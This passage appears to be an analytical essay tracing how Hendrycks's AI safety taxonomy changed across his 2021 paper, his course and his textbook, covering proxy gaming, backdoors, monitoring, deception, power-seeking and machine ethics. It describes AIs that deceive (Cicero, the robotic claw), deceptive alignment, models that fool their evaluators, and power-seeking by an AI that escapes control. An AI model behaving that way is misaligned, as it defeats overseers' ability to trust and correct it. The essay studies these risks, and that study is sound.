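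Yampolskiy had the same difficulty. He acknowledged that most of the problems on his list could fit several categories and said he had put each in the one where it was most likely to occur.

Overlap matters most to anyone who tries to add up the risks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 6% chance of a catastrophe to which an AI race contributes and a 5% chance of one to which malicious use contributes, and that these figures include a 4% chance of one involving both. The chance of a catastrophe involving at least one of them is

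$$6\% + 5\% - 4\% = 7\%,$$

not 11%. Someone who added the two figures would count the shared cases twice. The same mistake could exaggerate the benefits of prevention, because two policies might each take credit for averting the same disaster.

However, if a disaster needs several causes, removing one may prevent it. In the bioterrorism story, better security at the company could have kept the model from the extremists without changing their intentions. The overlap is therefore a minor problem in an introduction, where the sources mainly help readers see who could act. Governments can restrict access to dangerous models or negotiate with rivals, managers can improve their company's safety culture, and researchers can study how to control AI.

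Hendrycks's own remedies for the different risks also overlap more than they did. The conclusion of the 2023 paper proposed more research on control to address the dangers of highly intelligent AI. The textbook adds coordination, so that AI doesn't advance faster than societies can manage the risks. Slowing a race therefore becomes part of the defence against rogue AIs.

### Harms left to others

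Neither the paper nor the textbook covers every harm from AI. In the textbook's introduction, Hendrycks says that other writers have already dealt well with many present harms, such as harmful malfunctions, misinformation, breaches of privacy, reduced social connection and environmental damage. He concentrates on new risks from advanced systems that could cause serious, large-scale and sometimes irreversible damage, and for which societies are unprepared.

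He doesn't apply this limit strictly. He discusses disinformation at some length in the first chapter and includes a section on bias and fairness in a later one, and the healthcare program had already harmed patients. He mostly treats present harms as early examples of something worse or as conditions that could lead to it. Disinformation, for instance, matters in the book because AI might increase it until people can no longer agree on basic facts or act together against other dangers.

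Leaving these subjects to other authors is in slight tension with another argument in the same chapter. Hendrycks writes that ongoing harms, catastrophes and existential risks are "deeply intertwined", and that ignoring the lesser ones makes people used to them and lets society "drift into danger". If he is right about the connection, someone who reads only about catastrophes will miss some of their causes, although leaving a subject to others isn't the same as ignoring it, and no single book could cover everything. Environmental damage is the clearest omission, because the four sources describe how AI could cause a disaster, while data centres' use of electricity and water does harm even when nothing goes wrong.

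## The pillars inside a chapter on single-agent safety

In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the four pillars make up "Single-Agent Safety", the chapter that Hendrycks matches with rogue AIs. It covers how to make one AI system safe, while later chapters cover what happens when many systems and developers interact. The chapter takes up 61 of the main text's 494 pages (pages 117 to 177).

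The chapter now covers monitoring first, in about 17 pages, followed by robustness in 15 and alignment in 19. Systemic safety gets about two pages, as does a section on how safety research relates to general capabilities. The pillars filled most of the 2021 paper and 13 of the course's 23 lectures, but only about an eighth of the book.

### Where each problem went

| Problem | 2021 paper | 2022 course | Textbook |
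|---|---|---|---|
| Rare events | Robustness | Robustness and hazard analysis | "Safety Engineering" chapter |
| Adversarial attacks | Robustness | Robustness | Robustness |
| Proxy gaming | Alignment | Monitoring | Robustness |
| Backdoors | Monitoring | Monitoring | Robustness |
| Anomaly detection | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring |
| Calibration | Monitoring | Monitoring | No section |
| Emergent capabilities | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring |
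| Transparency | No section | Monitoring | Monitoring |
| Unintended goals | Alignment | Monitoring | Monitoring |
| Honesty and deception | Monitoring | Alignment | Alignment |
| Power-seeking | Alignment, in half a sentence | Alignment | Alignment |
| Value learning and clarification | Alignment | Alignment | "Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics" chapter |
| Side effects | Alignment | Optional readings | No section |
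| Cyberdefence | Systemic safety | Systemic safety | Systemic safety |
| Forecasting and decision-making | Systemic safety | Systemic safety | Systemic safety |
| Cooperative AI | A possible future topic | Systemic safety | "Collective Action Problems" chapter |
| Biosecurity | A use for anomaly detection | No lecture | Systemic safety |
| Information environment | No section | No lecture | Systemic safety |

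Hendrycks explains why he moved some of these topics, such as proxy gaming, but not others. He gives no reason for moving backdoors to the robustness section, where they appear alongside attacks that extract a model's training data or steal its parameters. He may have moved them late, since the chapter's introduction still lists them under monitoring and the discussion of deception refers readers to the monitoring section for them. He probably grouped them with the other attacks because all of these are things an attacker does to a model, though the usual way to find a backdoor is to inspect the model, which is monitoring work.

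### Monitoring

The monitoring pillar began with anomaly detection in 2021, but the textbook's section on monitoring covers that topic in a single paragraph at the end. About half of the section is on transparency. One reason Hendrycks gives for transparency is that competent deception is hard to tell from genuine helpfulness by a model's behavior alone, so operators may need signs from inside the model.

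Asking the model to explain itself isn't enough. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (a), until it always chose (a). When they then asked it to explain its answers to questions with other correct answers, it produced plausible arguments for (a) and left out the real reason. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier, can also mislead. Many of them look much the same for an untrained network as for a trained one, so they can't show what the trained one has learned.

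Hendrycks is more hopeful about representation reading, a part of representation engineering. Researchers give a model pairs of prompts, one asking it to speak as an honest person and the other as a dishonest one. They record the network's internal activity for each prompt and look for a consistent difference. They can then check for the same pattern when the model answers real questions.

The monitoring section also covers how a model might acquire goals that nobody gave it. Training can produce a "mesa-optimiser", a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. For example, a network trained on mazes might learn only a rule of thumb, such as following the right-hand wall, or it might learn a general method for solving any maze. With a general method, the network has a goal of its own, and its developers know only that pursuing it worked well in training. Goals can also arise through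 "intrinsification", in which a means becomes an end. A teenager may start listening to a band to fit in with friends and end up loving the music. Similarly, an AI that often benefited from gaining resources might come to seek them for their own sake.

This is a strange place for the topic, since the course had defined alignment as reducing the hazards of models that pursue the wrong goals. Hendrycks probably grouped such goals with emergent capabilities because both can appear unplanned during training. As a result, the alignment section describes what a model with bad goals might do, two sections after the chapter explains how a model gets them.

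Calibration has no section in the chapter, and Hendrycks doesn't say why. It probably seemed less urgent in a chapter about losing control of AI, because calibration helps operators guard against honest mistakes, while a deceptive model could be well calibrated on routine questions. He is unlikely to have dropped it for making models more capable, since many calibration methods leave accuracy unchanged. The omission still matters for the chapter on safety engineering, which recommends models that stop when their confidence drops too low, because an overconfident model would carry on.

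### Proxy gaming as a robustness problem

Proxy gaming has appeared under three different pillars. The 2021 paper put it under alignment but already called for proxies that are harder to fool. In comments on the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest, Hendrycks gave proxy gaming as the reason adversarial robustness matters for existential risk. The course's *Schedule* nevertheless listed it under monitoring, in the lecture on detecting emergent behaviour. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a workshop talk, Hendrycks (2023) put it under robustness, arguing that a system trained to maximise a proxy is "functionally adversarial" to it.

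The argument is easiest to follow with a learned reward model. Developers who want a language model to give helpful answers can't have people judge millions of them. Instead they ask people which of two answers is better, many times over, and train a reward model to predict these judgements. They then train the language model to score highly with the reward model. The score of an answer $y$ is

$$\hat r(y) = r(y) + e(y),$$

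where $r(y)$ is how good the answer really is and $e(y)$ is the reward model's error. The language model can raise its score by increasing either term.

Suppose the reward model scores answers out of 10 and is right about 9,999 of 10,000 possible answers, the best of which deserves a 9. It gives the remaining answer, which is confident nonsense, a 10. Someone who checks a random sample of 100 answers has a 99% chance of missing the mistake, but a language model that searches all 10,000 for the highest score will choose the nonsense every time. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model will work in training. Accuracy on the inputs an optimiser will find matters more, and adversarial robustness research tries to improve it.

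A worked example in the textbook helps to explain why such mistakes are hard to eliminate. A simple classifier multiplies each of its ten inputs by a weight of 1 or −1, adds up the results to get $z$, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For one input, $z = -3$ and the probability is about 5%. An attacker may change each of the ten numbers by at most 0.5. Moving every number in the direction that raises $z$ adds $10 \times 0.5 = 5$, so $z$ becomes 2 and the probability rises to 88%. Changing only one number would shift $z$ by at most 0.5. With 1,000 numbers of equal weight, changes of 0.005 would have the same effect as changing all ten by 0.5, and networks that process images or long texts take at least that many numbers as input.

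Researchers can also measure proxy gaming directly. In his talk, Hendrycks described a method from a paper by John Schulman, one of the co-authors of the 2021 paper, and others:

1. They train a "gold standard" reward model on real human comparisons, to stand in for what people want.
2. This model makes artificial comparisons, which they use to train a second reward model, the proxy.
3. They train a language model to maximise the proxy's score.
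4. They score the results with both reward models and see whether the two scores come apart.

With enough training, they do. The method saves labor because nobody has to judge the final answers, but it can't reveal mistakes that the gold-standard model and the proxy share.

The robustness argument works less well for proxies that aren't learned. The boat in the 2021 paper's racing game got a high score without finishing the race, but the game counted its points correctly. Similarly, YouTube could measure watch time perfectly and still promote extreme videos, because watch time leaves out much of what the company cares about. Hendrycks calls such omissions structural errors, and making the measurement harder to fool doesn't fix them. He expects that future models may become good at representing a wide range of human values, after which the main question will be whether optimisers can fool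 them. If he is right, robustness will be the natural place for proxy gaming, although alignment was a better place for it when the proxy was a points counter or watch time.

The robustness section ends by discussing AI systems that evaluate other AI systems, which may become necessary as people grow too slow or unreliable to do so. A model that can fool its evaluator during training learns the wrong values, and if it can fool the evaluator after release, people can't rely on the evaluator's warnings. Hendrycks doesn't know whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage, but attackers have usually had it in research on adversarial examples. He adds that using more evaluators may not help against subtle attacks.

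### Deception

Deception and power take up about 16 of the alignment section's 19 pages. The question of which values an AI should serve moved to a later chapter, which left more room to discuss the danger that operators lose control.

The course had taught honesty as a goal, while the textbook treats deception as a hazard and defines it broadly as any process in which an AI causes a person to believe something false. An AI can deceive as a strategy. One that researchers trained to play the board game Stratego learned to bluff without being told to. An AI can also deceive by imitation. Cicero, which played the game Diplomacy against people who didn't know it was an AI, went offline for ten minutes and then told an opponent that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. People can also instruct a model to write scams or propaganda.

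Hendrycks even counts "accidental" deception, such as a model quoting an old petrol price because it has no newer data. By the distinction he had drawn in the course, that model is honest but not truthful, so the broader definition brings ordinary inaccuracy back into safety research. But he recognises the difference at the end of the discussion, writing that advances in general capabilities may fix imitative deception while making other kinds worse.

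The most dangerous kind of deception is deceptive alignment, in which a model seeks good evaluations only to serve a hidden goal. Hendrycks contrasts it with simpler cheating by a simulated robotic claw. People trained the claw to grasp a ball by judging videos of it, and it learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only seemed to be holding the ball. The chapter uses this example twice, under robustness to show a limit of supervision and under alignment to show deception. A second camera would have exposed the claw, but a deceptively aligned model might pass any such test and behave well until its operators stopped watching. Hendrycks therefore thinks researchers will also have to inspect the model's internals.

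Research on backdoors might help here. In his talk, Hendrycks argued that if researchers can't find the backdoors that people plant, they have little hope of finding what a very intelligent AI might hide. This is a good reason to take failures to find planted backdoors seriously, though success would be weaker evidence that researchers could find what such an AI hides.

### Power-seeking

The textbook spends about ten pages on power, a topic whose lecture the course had postponed. This change is probably because the book draws on many disciplines and isn't limited to empirical research. Much of its discussion of power is based on political science.

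One of the definitions Hendrycks offers is "prospective power", roughly the total impact an agent is likely to have:

$$\text{Power}(\pi, s) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P(\pi, s)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n} \gamma^t\, \lvert I(s_t) \rvert\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, meaning how it behaves in each situation, and $s$ is its current situation. A possible future $\tau$ is a sequence of situations $s_0, \dots, s_n$, and $I$ measures the agent's impact in each of them, for example in money or wellbeing. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later effects less weight. The formula adds up the impact in each possible future, then averages these totals, weighted by each future's probability.

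With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that has an impact of 10 units at each of three steps has a prospective power of $10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1$. An agent with the same resources that is half as likely to act at each step has half that power. The vertical bars mean that harm and benefit count equally, so a very helpful AI also counts as powerful.

However, an evaluator must know an agent's policy to calculate its prospective power. An AI waiting to make a treacherous turn would have enormous prospective power, but an evaluator who assumed it would keep behaving well might calculate that it had very little.

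Hendrycks thinks power-seeking may arise in narrower circumstances than earlier writers assumed. He regards the claim that power is useful for almost any goal as nearly a tautology, because people often define power as the ability to achieve many goals. Even if power is useful, seeking it may be irrational. Someone who hates traffic could become president and travel by motorcade, but avoiding rush hour is easier. A robot that has to fetch milk quickly has no time to get rich first, and an agent that grabs too much power may provoke others to unite against it.

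The milk and traffic examples are convincing because the tasks are short. An AI told to earn as much money as possible over many years might reach a different conclusion, and Hendrycks expects people to give some AIs such goals.

Hendrycks also borrows from structural realism, a theory of international relations in which states seek power because no higher authority will protect them. An AI would be in a similar position if it wanted to survive, had no protector, could be harmed, planned rationally for the long term and was unsure of others' intentions. An AI that had escaped human control, or that worked for criminals, might meet all five conditions. Most of these depend on other agents, so the argument goes beyond single-agent safety. The remedies do too. For instance, he suggests transparency research that would let AIs verify one another's intentions.

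### The redefinition of systemic safety

In the textbook, systemic safety means using AI to defend society against risks from AI. The earlier research agenda, in the 2021 paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, mainly aimed to protect AI systems from their surroundings. The change was gradual, since *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* already warned of AI-assisted attacks on power grids, and the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the course spoke of making the world "better equipped to handle the development of AI".

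Cyberdefence is still included, and biosecurity has been added. AI could look for signs of new diseases in sewage, forecast their spread and speed up vaccine development. It could also screen orders for synthetic genes so that companies don't unknowingly help somebody build a pathogen. Hendrycks suggests improving the information environment with automatic fact-checking and watermarks that identify AI-generated content. He now includes forecasting tools for leaders under this topic and repeats the warning about relying on them too much.

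He introduces these topics as defences against dangers that AI may make worse. He probably chose biosecurity and the information environment because the book's first chapter describes AI helping terrorists design viruses and spreading disinformation on a large scale.

The new definition answers an objection that zeshen made to the course in 2022, that better cyberdefence doesn't help to align AI with human values. Cyberdefence no longer needs to do that if the aim is a society that can withstand attacks. But the definition also makes the limits of the field less clear, because it takes in measures that aren't machine learning research. Hendrycks recommends better ventilation, ultraviolet lights that kill germs, and stocks of masks, and thinks such investments could be even more valuable than AI tools. They might well save more lives in a pandemic.

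### Safety and general capabilities

The course left the balance between safety and capabilities to its final section on existential risk. The textbook discusses it directly after the pillars and uses it as a test for research in all of them. General capabilities are abilities that improve performance on a wide range of tasks, such as reasoning, planning and following instructions.

Their effect on safety is mixed. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but it may also be better at deceiving people and gaming its proxies. Researchers can also increase capabilities without meaning to. For example, they developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method with a learned reward model described above, to make AI safer. But it also made language models better at many of the tasks users give them, which can speed up the arrival of new dangers.

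Progress in safety is hard to separate from progress in general capabilities because capabilities tend to rise together. Across language models, scores in subjects as different as philosophy, mathematics and biology have correlations above 0.8, so scores in one subject account for more than 64% (0.8 squared) of the variation in another. A safety test may partly measure the same general ability. In his talk, Hendrycks described how a researcher could use ten times as much data, see a safety test score rise, and publish the result as progress in safety.

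His remedy is to report a measure of capability beside the measure of safety and to look for safety gains larger than the usual trend predicts. For example, suppose each extra point of capability goes with half a point of safety across many models. If a new method adds six points of capability and four of safety, the trend accounts for three of the safety points, and the method itself contributes only one.

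Hendrycks thinks research can make models safer without making them more capable in general, as work on robust image classifiers has done. Similarly, better backdoor detectors don't make a model better at writing code. The record on robustness is less clear for language models, as he conceded in 2022.

The test also misses one way that safety research can speed up AI. If a company holds back a powerful model because people can easily get around its safeguards, stronger safeguards may allow the company to release it. The research would then have put a more capable system into wide use without adding to the model's capabilities. Hendrycks advises researchers to measure their effect on several sources of risk, but a company's decisions are hard to predict with a benchmark.

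### Whether the pillars were demoted

The pillars' smaller share of pages doesn't by itself show that Hendrycks considers them less important. The 2021 paper was for ML researchers, whereas the textbook is also for people who have never studied AI, and it spends 63 pages on the basics. Some material also moved out of the pillars to get more room elsewhere. At nearly 80 pages, the chapter on values is longer than the chapter on all four pillars. Hendrycks still concludes that a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, even without misuse or arms races.

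"Demotion" better describes what happened to systemic safety. It had three of the course's 13 lectures on the pillars but has only about two of the chapter's 61 pages. It also fits badly under the heading of single-agent safety, because work such as testing sewage for viruses doesn't make any AI system safer. Hendrycks acknowledges this when he introduces it as going "beyond making individual AIs more safe". The topic would have fitted better in the governance chapter's sections on resilience and information security. Perhaps he left it in this chapter to keep the four pillars together.

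There is little evidence on whether the field has since moved away from the technical problems. In 2026, Kroll and colleagues argued that no property of a model can establish safety on its own, but that is an argument about what researchers ought to do. A course outline that MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, had online in April 2026 suggests that the field has not moved away. It has units on misspecified rewards, deception, oversight and interpretability, as well as one on governance and liability. The outline is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because a group that introduces students to safety research may favour technical topics. It also places specification gaming, another name for proxy gaming, under alignment, where Hendrycks had put it in 2021.

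## Separating control of AI from the choice of values

In 2021 alignment covered both what an AI system should value and how to make it act on those values. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* proposed teaching models about wellbeing, fairness and the law, as well as ways to keep agents from causing wanton harm in simulated environments. The course's first slide described alignment research as an attempt "to build models that represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values". In "Open Problems in AI X-Risk" (2022), Hendrycks called machine ethics, the study of how to make models act ethically, "an alternative formulation of Alignment".

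He put ethics at the centre for two reasons. Many researchers were training models on what he called task preferences, such as which of two book summaries a person likes better. Tastes in summaries may matter little once AI has transformed the world, whereas people will probably still care about knowledge, friendship and autonomy. Training on task preferences also tends to increase general capabilities, because people prefer smarter models.

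In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks splits alignment into control and machine ethics. Control means directly influencing an AI's propensities (what it tends to do) and reducing its inherent hazards. Machine ethics means making those propensities beneficial to other people and to society. The chapter on single-agent safety deals mainly with control. The choice of values has its own chapter, "Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics", in the part of the book called "Ethics and Society" rather than the part called "Safety".

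### The renaming in the course syllabus

A syllabus on the Center for AI Safety's repository page for the course also uses the word "control". It renames the "Alignment" pillar "Control" and keeps almost the same definition. The pillar still includes machine ethics, along with honesty, value learning and "intrasystem goals", the subgoals that can displace the goal they were meant to serve. The textbook, by contrast, moved ethics out of the pillar.

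The date of the renaming is unknown. *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*, a notice for the February to April 2023 run, still used "alignment", though the teachers may already have dropped the term. The opening section of the syllabus with the new name is titled "Safety Engineering", as it was in the course's schedule by early 2023, so the syllabus may date from about then or later.

Other teachers use the word "control" differently. MAIA's course outline groups control with oversight, including monitoring and having AI systems debate one another, while Hendrycks treats monitoring as a separate pillar.

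### Law, fairness and markets

The chapter on values begins with a list of things people commonly want AI to do, such as obey its user, be fair, follow a democratic process and make people happy. These goals conflict when a user orders something unfair or a majority votes for something that makes people miserable. Hendrycks therefore examines the possible guides for AI behavior separately.

There is a good case for including the law among them, because citizens of a democracy have a say in it and courts have tested it on real disputes for generations. The law also combines rules with standards. A $200 fine for driving faster than 70 miles per hour is a rule. It is hard to misread, but it applies to a driver who speeds up briefly to avoid a pedestrian and not to one who takes a blind bend at exactly 70. A judge who sensibly applies a standard against unreasonable driving would decide both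 cases correctly. Rules therefore help when an AI misinterprets instructions, and standards help when it looks for loopholes.

However, much harmful behaviour is legal. In the United States, people generally have no duty to rescue a stranger, even when they could do so without any loss to themselves, and publishing instructions for building a bomb can be legal. Legislatures have also permitted slavery and racial discrimination. Some offences depend on a person's knowledge or intent, which an AI may not have. Hendrycks concludes that AI systems should obey the law as a minimum but also need ethics.

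Fairness has several definitions, which can contradict one another. More than 100 American jurisdictions used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. Its makers replied that it was calibrated, meaning that its risk levels matched how often people reoffended. With a calibrated program, for example, 60% of the people labelled high risk and 20% of those labelled low risk might reoffend in both groups. COMPAS could be calibrated and still make more wrong predictions of reoffending for black defendants.

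| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| People labelled high risk | 75 | 25 |
| People labelled high risk who don't reoffend | 30 | 10 |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

The labels are equally accurate guides for both groups, but a person in group A who won't reoffend is about four times as likely to get the worse label as someone in group B who won't reoffend. Mathematicians have proved that no program can be calibrated, have equal error rates and give favourable decisions equally often across groups, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Removing sensitive information from the data doesn't reliably help either. Some programs that screened job applications without data on gender still marked women down, because they had learned to associate certain colleges with women.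 So even with an instruction to "be fair", somebody still has to decide which kind of fairness matters.

The case for letting markets shape AI rests on efficiency and growth. Under strict conditions, free trade leads to a result in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. As economies grew, average life expectancy also rose, from just under 40 years at the start of the twentieth century to about 70. But an efficient result can be very unequal. Suppose a customer would pay up to $20 for a book and the shop would accept $10. At $15, each gains $5. If the shop used AI to work out the customer's limit, it could charge $20 and take the whole $10. The total gain is the same, so a system that maximised only the total would rate both prices equally.

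Markets also reward companies for taking risks with other people's lives. Hendrycks imagines a company whose new AI would make every employee a thousand times richer but has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Most people would refuse the gamble, but the company might accept it because its worst financial outcome is bankruptcy.

### Wellbeing and preferences

Laws and markets are at best indirect ways to make people's lives go well, so Hendrycks also considers aiming at wellbeing directly. Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. Hedonists define it as the balance of pleasure over pain, and preference theorists as getting what one prefers. Objective goods theorists believe things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them, a view that critics find elitist.

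Chatbots built on these theories would behave differently. A hedonist's chatbot might try to entertain its users, while an objective goods theorist's might encourage them to finish their projects. A preference theorist's might treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction. It could then learn to keep people talking by being friendly and then distant, so that they long for the friendliness to return.

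Preferences matter most to engineers, because different kinds of preference go with different ways of training a model.

| Preference | Meaning | Possible way to learn it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed | What a person chooses | Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour | Choices can result from mistakes, addiction or manipulation |
| Stated | What a person reports | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People may give respectable answers or misjudge difficult work |
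| Idealised | What a person would prefer if suitably informed | An AI "ideal advisor", so far only a proposal | Nobody knows quite how to work it out |

Inferring preferences from behaviour can be misleading. A smoker who wants to quit still appears to prefer cigarettes, and a chess player who loses a game didn't necessarily want to lose. Asking people avoids some of these errors but raises the problem of which answers to count. If parents want their children's wishes to come true, counting the parents' preferences gives extra weight to children with devoted families. Some people also wish their neighbours harm. Idealised preferences, which are those people would have if fully informed, aren't based on false beliefs but may be alien to the person. Someone who loves country music might have an idealised preference for opera and yet be miserable listening to it.

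Manipulation is a deeper problem for the preference theory. If wellbeing consists only of satisfied preferences, an AI could improve people's wellbeing by persuading them to want whatever is easiest to provide. Anyone who objects to this must think that something else matters too, such as happiness or the freedom to decide for oneself.

### Happiness and the artificial conscience

Happiness avoids some of these puzzles, and researchers have begun to estimate it. They asked people to rate how pleasant many written scenarios were and trained a language model to predict the ratings. In one scenario, a train is heading towards three people and the narrator can pull a lever to divert it towards one. The model predicted a rating of −4.6 if the narrator pulled the lever and −7.9 if not, so it rated pulling it as less bad.

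In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks suggests using such scores as an "artificial conscience". An agent estimates the reward for each possible action, and a separate model scores the action's effect on wellbeing. If that score is below a threshold, a fixed penalty is subtracted from the estimated reward. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 from a harmful action and 8 from a harmless one. A penalty of 5 reduces the harmful action's reward to 5, so the agent chooses the harmless one. But if the agent expected a reward of 14 from the harmful action, the penalty would only reduce it to 9, and the agent would still choose harm. A fixed penalty therefore works as a prohibition only if it is larger than any extra reward the agent could gain by doing harm.

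The scores may also be too crude for difficult choices. When a ten-year-old girl asked Amazon's voice assistant Alexa for a challenge, it told her to touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. Hendrycks gives this action a score of −6, which would have been enough to flag it. But if that score is on the same scale as the train example, touching the coin scores worse than steering a train into somebody. That kind of error would be tolerable in an artificial conscience that only had to block plainly dangerous suggestions, but not in a system that weighed one harm against another.

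An AI that maximised happiness might do so by the most direct means, such as drugging people or stimulating their brains. Most people dislike this idea, which suggests that they value more than pleasant feelings. Counting autonomy as a good too would rule out forced pleasure, but the AI would then need a way to trade autonomy off against happiness.

### Adding up wellbeing across people

Even a perfect measure of one person's wellbeing wouldn't tell an AI what to do when people's interests conflict. A social welfare function combines everyone's wellbeing into one number. The textbook's general formula is

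$$W = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(w_1^{1-\gamma} + w_2^{1-\gamma} + \cdots + w_n^{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the individuals' levels of wellbeing and $\gamma$ sets how much priority goes to those who are worse off. If $\gamma$ is 0, the formula is a simple sum, which is the utilitarian answer. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, only the worst-off person counts. This is the "maximin" rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls. One objection to maximin is that a habitual grouch who always reports low wellbeing would determine every decision.

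Take a choice between two policies for two people. One policy gives them wellbeing of 10 and 2, and the other gives them 6 and 5. By simple addition the unequal policy wins, by 12 to 11. With $\gamma = \tfrac12$, the formula ranks policies by the sum of the square roots:

$$\sqrt{10} + \sqrt{2} \approx 4.58, \qquad \sqrt{6} + \sqrt{5} \approx 4.69.$$

Now the more equal policy ranks higher. The order changes when $\gamma$ is about 0.34, so two developers who agreed on every fact about these people could still build systems that chose different policies, if they used different values of $\gamma$.

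The result also depends on where the scale starts. If researchers added 10 points to everyone's score, the policies would give 20 and 12, or 16 and 15. The unequal policy would then win even with square roots, by 7.94 to 7.87. Under a simple sum, adding a constant never changes the order. The starting point matters in practice for anyone who wants to use a model's estimates in the formula. The scores in the train example are negative and have no real square root, so researchers would have to shift the scale first, and the size of the shift could decide the outcome.

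The economist John Harsanyi gave another reason to prefer the sum. He assumed that people are rational, meaning they maximise their expected wellbeing. He also required society to be indifferent whenever everyone is, and to favour any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. He showed that under these conditions society must add up wellbeing. The square-root rule breaks the conditions when there is risk. Suppose one person can have wellbeing of 5.5 for certain, or toss a coin for either 10 or 2. The toss averages 6, so the person prefers it. But the average of the square roots is about 2.29 for the toss and 2.35 for the certain option, so an AI following the rule would choose the certain option against the preference of the only person affected.

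Hendrycks presents Harsanyi's theorem as a compelling reason others have given for the utilitarian function. But in the chapter's conclusion, he guesses that AI should give extra weight to the worse off, with wellbeing based on happiness or objective goods. He doesn't explain why he is willing to give up Harsanyi's conditions.

### A moral parliament

All these guides allow for uncertainty about which moral view is right. Hendrycks gives the example of Alex, who can save a friend from a murderer by lying. Alex assigns a 60% chance to utilitarianism, which strongly favours the lie. Alex also assigns 30% to deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules and under which this lie is wrong, and 10% to contractarianism, which bases morality on what people would agree to and mildly favours the lie.

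Alex could simply follow the likeliest theory, but this ignores how strongly the others object. Another method is to score the lie under each theory and weight the scores by probability. With scores of +500, −1,000 and +100, the result is

$$0.6 \times 500 - 0.3 \times 1000 + 0.1 \times 100 = 10,$$

so Alex should lie. The margin is tiny. If Alex moved one percentage point from utilitarianism to deontology, the total would be −5 and the advice would be to tell the truth. The scores are also largely invented, and a theory that forbids lying absolutely might call for a score of minus infinity, which would outweigh all the others however unlikely the theory was.

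Hendrycks prefers a moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates negotiate and then vote. Alex's parliament would have 60 utilitarians, 30 deontologists and 10 contractarians. Under majority rule the utilitarians would win every time, so each option instead gets a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. If nobody changed sides, there would be a 70% chance that Alex would lie. The deontologists and utilitarians both dislike leaving the decision to chance, which gives them a reason to compromise, for example by having Alex withhold the truth without lying. AI systems could play the delegates, and people could read transcripts of their debates. The delegates could also represent groups such as commuters and local residents instead of theories.

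Hendrycks expects this arrangement to make extreme decisions less likely, but that depends on the delegates' willingness to bargain. A faction with 1% of the seats that refused every compromise would have a 63% chance of winning at least one of 100 votes, which could be disastrous if a decision it won were irreversible. Someone must also choose which theories or groups are represented and allocate the seats, which Hendrycks admits could be politically contentious.

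### Whether control can do without values

Controlling an AI and choosing its values are different problems. An obedient AI can serve a dictator, and good values don't help if the AI doesn't act on them. The 2021 paper made the second point with its comparison to sociopaths, and the textbook adds that an AI might use an excellent understanding of human feelings to manipulate people. Teaching models more about ethics therefore doesn't guarantee better control of them.

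The split also clarifies a complaint by zeshen, the engineer who reviewed the course. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, zeshen liked the overview of ethics but found its relevance to practical safety unclear, and asked whether the idea was to load ethical systems into AI. The course's tests of moral behaviour looked to zeshen like complicated pattern recognition on labelled data. The engineer also thought that researchers still didn't know how to make an AI pursue anything people care about. In the textbook's terms, that is a problem of control, and ethics is of little practical use until somebody solves it. But the complaint goes too far if it means that ethics can wait, because people would still have to choose the goals of an AI they could control.

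In 2022, Hendrycks listed several criticisms of machine ethics. One was that linking alignment with ethics would intimidate technical researchers, and that they should hear about task preferences instead. Another was that few researchers had taken an ethics course and that those who hadn't might produce poor but influential work. Under the new division, an engineer can study how to make a model forget dangerous knowledge without first deciding whether hedonism is true. Whether talk of ethics deters engineers remains an open question, since Hendrycks offered no evidence on it.

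Switching to task preferences would still have involved an ethical choice. Hendrycks noted in the same list that modelling preferences means implicitly adopting preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible.

The same is true of much control research. To steer a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, somebody has to decide whose feedback to collect and what the raters should look for. Suppose 60% of raters prefer blunt medical advice and 40% prefer gentle advice. A single reward model trained on all their comparisons will tend to score blunt advice higher, so the minority gets the majority's choice even though nobody decided that the majority should prevail. Training on stated preferences also favours what people say they like over what they would want on reflection. Hendrycks warns that raters may mark down true but inconvenient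 statements.

Other control techniques also involve choices about values. A developer who strengthens a model's internal pattern for honesty has decided that honesty matters, and one who removes dangerous knowledge has decided which knowledge is too dangerous. Even the narrow aim of making an AI do what its operator wants puts the operator's wishes ahead of everyone else's. Some techniques involve fewer of these choices than others. A reliable off-switch is useful to people with very different values, whereas training a reward model on human ratings builds in judgments about thousands of particular questions.

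The textbook's arrangement shows that the split works better for dividing questions than for dividing techniques. The artificial conscience blocks actions, which makes it a method of control, but Hendrycks describes it in the chapter on values because it needs a measure of wellbeing. If researchers treat control as purely technical and leave values to somebody else, the company that trains the model will usually choose them. Hendrycks thinks that, by default, businesses' economic incentives will probably shape how AI systems are developed, and that the systems will probably follow only parts of the law.

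## Collective action problems and evolutionary pressure

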